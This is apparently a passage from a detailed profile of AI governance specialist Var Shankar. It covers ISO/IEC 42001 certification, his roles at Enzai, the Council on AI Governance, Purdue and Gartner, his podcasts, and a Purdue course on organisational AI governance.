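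The standard is probably widely accepted largely because it prescribes so little. Countries with very different politics can agree on a document that leaves contested values to each organisation. In the argument about China, Shankar and Dawson wanted international standards to reflect democratic values and their critics feared the opposite, but ISO/IEC 42001 takes a position on very few of the questions that divide them.

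### The position in late 2026

Shankar's optimism about ISO/IEC 42001 has held up well. In a mid-2026 article for CEPA, a policy research centre, Anda Bologa called the standard AI's first global trust mark and listed Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the companies with certificates. KPMG Canada (2026) announced its own certificate in August and said the experience would help it advise clients.

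There is no good count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) leaves out that standard, though it covers 16 other management standards, including the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, which has 96,709 certificates. The best-known holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are large firms, and at least three (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft) have certificates that cover only parts of their AI operations. Bologa points out that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT gives accurate answers or that nobody can misuse Claude.

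ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, to make their work competent and consistent. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) gives the standard's publication date as 6 July 2025, about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 came out. Auditors who certified companies before then had only the general rules for management systems to follow. In January 2026 Britain's accreditation service accredited the British Standards Institution, the first certifier under its scheme for ISO/IEC 42001. Together these steps bring certification much closer to the independent delivery that Shankar and Casovan had asked for in 2022.

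Progress in the EU has been slower. Hadfield and colleagues had asked whether the market would be ready when the rules required certification. The EU later postponed some of its most demanding duties for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028. The European standards bodies did not publish the first standard to support the AI Act until July 2026. It covers how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act.

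An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring that presumption. Bologa expects companies to adopt both standards, and thinks large companies can absorb the duplication while small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. So Shankar's "glue" has worked only in part, and the concern about small companies that he and Dawson tried to address remains.

The working group had hoped governments would lead demand, but it came largely from companies. Bologa describes nervous corporate customers who want evidence that an outsider has examined how a supplier manages AI. The group had mentioned large private buyers as an alternative, so its forecast was partly right.

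The G7 code is harder to judge. The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page describes a framework through which developers of advanced AI can report how they reduce risk. In July 2026, the page also listed an article by Paula Goldman on how Salesforce sees the framework reducing fragmentation. One company's support is weak evidence that the framework is widely used. The companies also write the reports themselves, which falls short of the third-party checks that Shankar wanted from certification.

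### Advisory roles

Shankar's OECD profile lists him as a member of the OECD's network of AI experts and of that network's Expert Group on AI, Data and Privacy. It also lists him as a member of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance and of the Forum for Cooperation on AI at Brookings, a US think tank. His later World Economic Forum profile, from his time at Purdue, mentions the OECD and Brookings but not the Alliance, so that membership may have ended.

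Membership in these advisory and discussion groups does not give Shankar a vote on the text of an ISO standard. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, SC 42, works through national committees. Aurelie Jacquet, another adviser to the Institute, chaired Australia's committee, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions*. None of Shankar's profiles lists a comparable seat. His known involvement with ISO/IEC 42001 consists of advocating for it and contributing to the Canadian pilot, in which EY tried out a draft.

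### Writing on privacy

Shankar has also contributed to Tech Policy Press. As director of policy, he appeared on the Access Partnership podcast episode *Unlocking the Future of AI with Var Shankar* to discuss whether it was too early or too late to regulate AI. His most substantial later article, *When your AI knows you better than anyone* (Shankar, 2025), is about privacy, which is also the subject of his OECD expert group. It covers the personal information that people give to AI assistants. He cites a study of 300 tools in which more than 4% of prompts and 20% of uploaded files contained confidential information.

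Shankar recommends strong encryption and limits on how long companies keep conversations, such as automatic deletion after three months. He says governments should consider giving conversations with AI assistants protections like those for medical and legal records. He also says providers should publish how often their staff read conversations and how often courts and authorities demand them. He wants clear rules on who may read a person's conversations after death or incapacity, perhaps including defaults that override a platform's terms of service.

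He relies more on binding rules in this article than in his earlier work. In 2022 he presented certification as a way to cope with slow legislation, but here he repeatedly asks policymakers to impose requirements on companies. That makes sense for privacy, since users have little bargaining power over an assistant's terms.

Some of the proposals conflict. Shankar notes that strong encryption can lock out a family that lacks the password, and suggests that people leave instructions in their estate plans. He does not discuss the similar problem with automatic deletion. If a provider erased everything after three months, an heir legally entitled to a parent's conversations would find only the last few weeks.

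## Work since 2024: Enzai, the Council on AI Governance and Purdue

In May 2024 Shankar moved from a non-profit that wrote AI assessments to Enzai, a Belfast start-up that sells software for AI governance. He became its chief AI and privacy officer and took charge of a new office in New York, its first in North America. He probably stayed about a year. He later ran the Council on AI Governance and taught at Purdue University, and by August 2026 he was an analyst at Gartner, a research and advisory firm.

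### What Enzai sells

A group of lawyers and engineers founded Enzai in 2021. Ryan Donnelly, a co-founder, said demand from American and Canadian companies was "incredibly high" and they needed a leader in their own region. Enzai's announcement doesn't include customer numbers, so the size of the business Shankar took over is unknown. His job was to build the New York team and raise Enzai's profile in AI governance.

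A company uses the software in three steps. It lists its AI systems in an inventory, applies its policies and procedures to each one, and then measures how far it complies. Suppose an insurer registers 40 systems, including a tool that sorts claims. Its policy requires a risk assessment, a named human reviewer and an annual test for each system. Staff record each task as they finish it, and the compliance officer can see at any time that 30 of the 40 systems, or 75%, meet the policy. (The insurer and its numbers are invented.)

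That 75% figure depends on a complete inventory. If employees use ten more unregistered tools, and none of them meets the policy, the true figure is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Shankar had warned of this gap in his Armilla AI interview, a month before he joined Enzai. Enzai now also advertises software that finds the AI a customer's teams use and controls what AI agents can do. Its podcast page *EU AI Act with Kai Zenner*, which also describes the current product, lists connections to Amazon Bedrock, Databricks and other platforms on which companies build AI.

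The percentage also measures only task completion, so the insurer could score 100% and still have a claims tool that treats some customers badly. The Institute's questionnaire had a similar weakness.

### Selling software and writing assessments

The two jobs differ mainly in who relies on the result. The Institute designed its certificates to reassure outsiders, such as customers and investors. An Enzai customer can choose its own policies, enter its own evidence and keep the result private. The result is useful to managers, but it proves little to anyone else unless an outsider checks the records.

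A certification body may be tempted to be lenient with the companies that pay it. A software company has less reason to care who passes, but it benefits when rules are numerous and hard to follow. In its announcement, Enzai cited differences between regulatory regimes as a reason companies needed better governance, and Shankar said large enterprises wanted products that "bridge the gap between business, legal and technical teams". A few months earlier, he and Philip Dawson had asked governments to make it clearer which standards matter, a change that would have removed part of Enzai's sales pitch.

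The change was smaller than it might look. The Institute already got most of its income from corporate members and gave them tools for internal use. Software can also support certification by keeping the kind of records an auditor needs.

The market for AI governance is still small. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) puts spending at $492 million in 2026 and more than $1 billion by 2030, or growth of at least 19% a year. Gartner attributes much of this growth to fragmented regulation, which it expects to cover 75% of the world's economies by 2030. Gartner also earns money by advising companies on AI governance, so it has a financial interest in the market it is forecasting.

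### The Enzai podcast

Shankar's most visible work at Enzai was the *AI Governance Podcast*, which he hosted from July 2024. His first guest was Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who was closely involved in drafting the EU's AI Act. They discussed how the Act would take effect, which technical standards would support it, and where it conflicts with existing laws. In September 2024, he interviewed Ashley Casovan, his predecessor at the Institute (Shankar, 2024, *AI Governance Podcast*). She was by then managing director of the AI Governance Center at the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals.

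The January 2025 episode bears most directly on his earlier arguments. The guest was Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who favours "management-based" regulation of AI. Under this approach, the law requires each company to look for its own risks, plan how to deal with them and check whether the plan works, rather than prescribing particular safeguards. The topics Shankar (2025) lists in *AI Governance Podcast* include the great variety of AI uses and the idea that "leashes" are a better analogy than guardrails. Unlike a fixed guardrail, a leash allows movement as long as somebody is holding the other end.

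ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard Shankar had praised in 2024, works similarly but is voluntary. Management-based rules also give companies a reason to buy software like Enzai's, because companies must document their plans and checks. But regulators must be able to tell a serious plan from one the company won't follow, which takes expertise many governments lack. The episode notes list topics without attributing opinions, so they are poor evidence of how far Shankar agreed with his guest.

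Four more episodes between February and April 2025 covered publicly owned AI, the role Asian countries could play in global AI norms, how to explain generative AI to its users, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

### When he left Enzai

Enzai announced Shankar's arrival, but there is no similar announcement of his departure. GRC World Forums' *Chief AI and Privacy Officer, Enzai* lists him in that role for a session on 11 December 2024. Enzai's *Governing Digital Remains with Dr. Carl Öhman* (2026) also lists earlier podcast episodes, and the last one Shankar hosted is dated 1 April 2025. The Council on AI Governance released the first episode of a different podcast, which Shankar hosted, on 21 July 2025. So he probably left Enzai between April and July 2025, although he could have started the Council while he still worked there.

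Two posts on Enzai's website have later dates, but both appear to be reposts, so neither shows that Shankar was still there. The post introducing the Zenner interview, Shankar (2025), in *AI Governance Podcast*, is dated May 2025 but describes the AI Act as published "this month", which means July 2024. The post about Coglianese is dated October 2025, nine months after the episode came out. Matt McCallum was the host when the podcast resumed in February 2026.

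### The Council on AI Governance

Shankar's OECD profile lists him as the Council's founder, his World Economic Forum profile and AI Summit New York speaker page as its chair, and his Gartner profile as its executive director for one year. One person could easily hold all three titles at a small organisation. Very little about the Council is public, and none of these profiles gives its founding date, legal form, funding or other members.

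The Council's work is almost as unclear. According to the World Economic Forum profile, Shankar as chair helps organisations use AI in line with laws, frameworks and best practices. But the OECD profile describes his time at the Responsible AI Institute in nearly the same words, so this may be his standard description of himself. Right after mentioning the Council, the Gartner profile states that he helped "industry-leading organizations" set up AI governance programmes, but it names no clients. The Council may have been largely a vehicle for his own consulting, although its name suggests a body with members.

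The Council on AI Governance's one clear product is *The AI Rules Podcast* (2025). Shankar hosted six episodes of 20 to 31 minutes between July 2025 and May 2026. They focus more on governments and the most advanced models than the Enzai series did. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy non-profit, discussed the AI Act as a model for regulating such systems. Olivia Zhu, a former White House official, discussed President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Cathy Li discussed a World Economic Forum guide to responsible AI. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, discussed the RAISE Act, a state AI safety measure unrelated to the Institute's RAISE Benchmarks.

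The two episodes from 2026 return to problems from Shankar's earlier work. In March, Michelle De Mooy, a technology policy consultant, discussed risks that arise when AI systems interact. For example, two rival shops' pricing agents could each pass a careful review and then push prices up by reacting to each other. The Institute's system assessment and an inventory like Enzai's both cover one system at a time, so either could miss such a problem.

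In May the guest was Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford University and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. The notes in the Council on AI Governance's *Democracy, Governance and the AI Frontier* (2026) list two topics that Shankar had written about before: how to involve civil society in technical standards, and what a "mature ecosystem" of independent AI evaluators would look like. He and Dawson had proposed public funding for civil society's involvement. He was still asking about both topics in 2026, which suggests he did not regard either as settled.

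### Teaching at Purdue

Shankar's World Economic Forum profile describes him as a lecturer at Purdue's Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL). Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff co-direct the lab, a non-profit research centre in the university's political science department. GRAIL's *People* does not list Shankar among the faculty, affiliates and students, so his role was probably to teach rather than to do research there.

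The course, POL 52801, is a three-credit online class with no prerequisites. Purdue University's *Organizational Governance of Technology and AI* (2026), the spring 2026 syllabus, lists the instructor as "Dr. Daniel Schiff or Var Shankar (depending on semester)". It does not specify which of them taught that spring or who designed which part, so the design is best treated as joint work, especially since the reading list includes papers by both men.

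Students cover eight topics, at one or two weeks each depending on the length of the term.

| Topic | Main required material |
|---|---|
| 1. The corporate AI landscape | An article on ExxonMobil's use of data |
| 2. Data and AI software | Chapters of a data science primer and a short IBM video on data governance |
| 3. Soft law and ethics | A chapter of Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered AI* |
| 4. Hard law | A 2025 report for the US Congress on American and foreign approaches |
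| 5. Internal policies, risk management and controls | A chapter on AI ethics for businesses and Shankar's 2023 paper with Mills and Casovan |
| 6. Procurement, education and culture | A book chapter on people and AI at work, and a study of racial bias in a health-care algorithm |
| 7. Impact assessments and audits | Two chapters by Shneiderman and a video of industry views on impact assessments |
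| 8. Future trends | A McKinsey report on generative AI and jobs, and Shankar's essay with Dawson |

The health-care study is the most direct link to Shankar's Kaggle course. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that used patients' past medical costs to predict how much care they needed. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. This is what the Kaggle course calls measurement bias. The study also suits a lesson on procurement, because a hospital that buys such a tool may never see how the developer defined "need".

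The course covers certification surprisingly little, given that Shankar helps teach it. Certification has no topic of its own, and the Certification Working Group's 2024 report is optional reading under audits. Shankar's essay with Dawson is required, but it comes in the last topic, among future trends. This seems to reflect the field fairly, since far more companies have internal AI policies than certificates.

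### The final project

Half the grade comes from one project, in which each student acts as head of AI governance at a publicly traded company of their choice. The student first writes a two- or three-page outline covering the company's use of AI, its data, and the laws and soft law that apply to it. The final report is 10 to 12 pages long and adds governance tools, purchasing rules, impact assessments, accountability measures and likely future problems. The student also records a six- or seven-minute presentation for the board of directors.

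A student who chose a hospital chain, for instance, might start by listing the software that ranks patients for extra care. The report could then explain which health and discrimination laws apply, and recommend requiring suppliers to disclose what their models predict and hiring an outside firm for an annual audit. In the presentation, the student would have to persuade directors who may know little about AI that the audit is worth paying for. Shankar gave companies similar advice at the Institute.

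By the end of the course, students should also have a view on whether companies' AI governance advances the goals of society, and on which policies might bring companies' incentives closer to society's. This is a good question for future practitioners, but the project gives them limited practice at answering it. A board wants to know what is good for the company, and a student who concluded that the company's governance was mostly for show would find that hard to present to its directors. About half of the 13 required readings come from companies, consultancies or business publishers. Students who want to argue a more critical view would have to make much of their case in the weekly discussions, which count for 25% of the grade.

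The course allows students to use AI chatbots for background research, feedback on drafts, and brainstorming once they have tried it themselves. They may not use them to summarise the core readings or write their comments. Anyone who uses AI in a major assignment must describe how, and students write in software that keeps a revision history so the instructor can check. Instructors may also use AI. The discussion tool Perusall grades comments automatically, and an instructor reviews the work personally.

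### Gartner

Shankar's Gartner profile lists him as a senior director analyst but gives no start date. He may have joined around the middle of 2026, since the profile lists the Council under previous experience and the Council released a podcast episode in May 2026. The lengths of service in the profile are rough, with only two years listed for the Responsible AI Institute.

He advises chief information officers and heads of AI on matters such as policies, committees and the choice of tools. He also helps them work with AI platforms from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Although he is a lawyer, he does not give legal advice in this role. The profile still links him to the World Economic Forum's AI alliance, so his membership has probably not lapsed.

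The profile leaves out Enzai, perhaps for brevity, since it also leaves out Cravath and the British Columbia government. Enzai is the former employer that matters most here, because Shankar now helps clients evaluate tools and Enzai sells one. Gartner publishes a "Magic Quadrant" that compares AI governance platforms. Gartner's *Lauren Kornutick* names Kornutick, another analyst, as the lead author of that comparison, and nothing indicates that Shankar has rated Enzai or favoured it. Still, a client who asks him which platform to buy would want to know that he once worked for one of the sellers.
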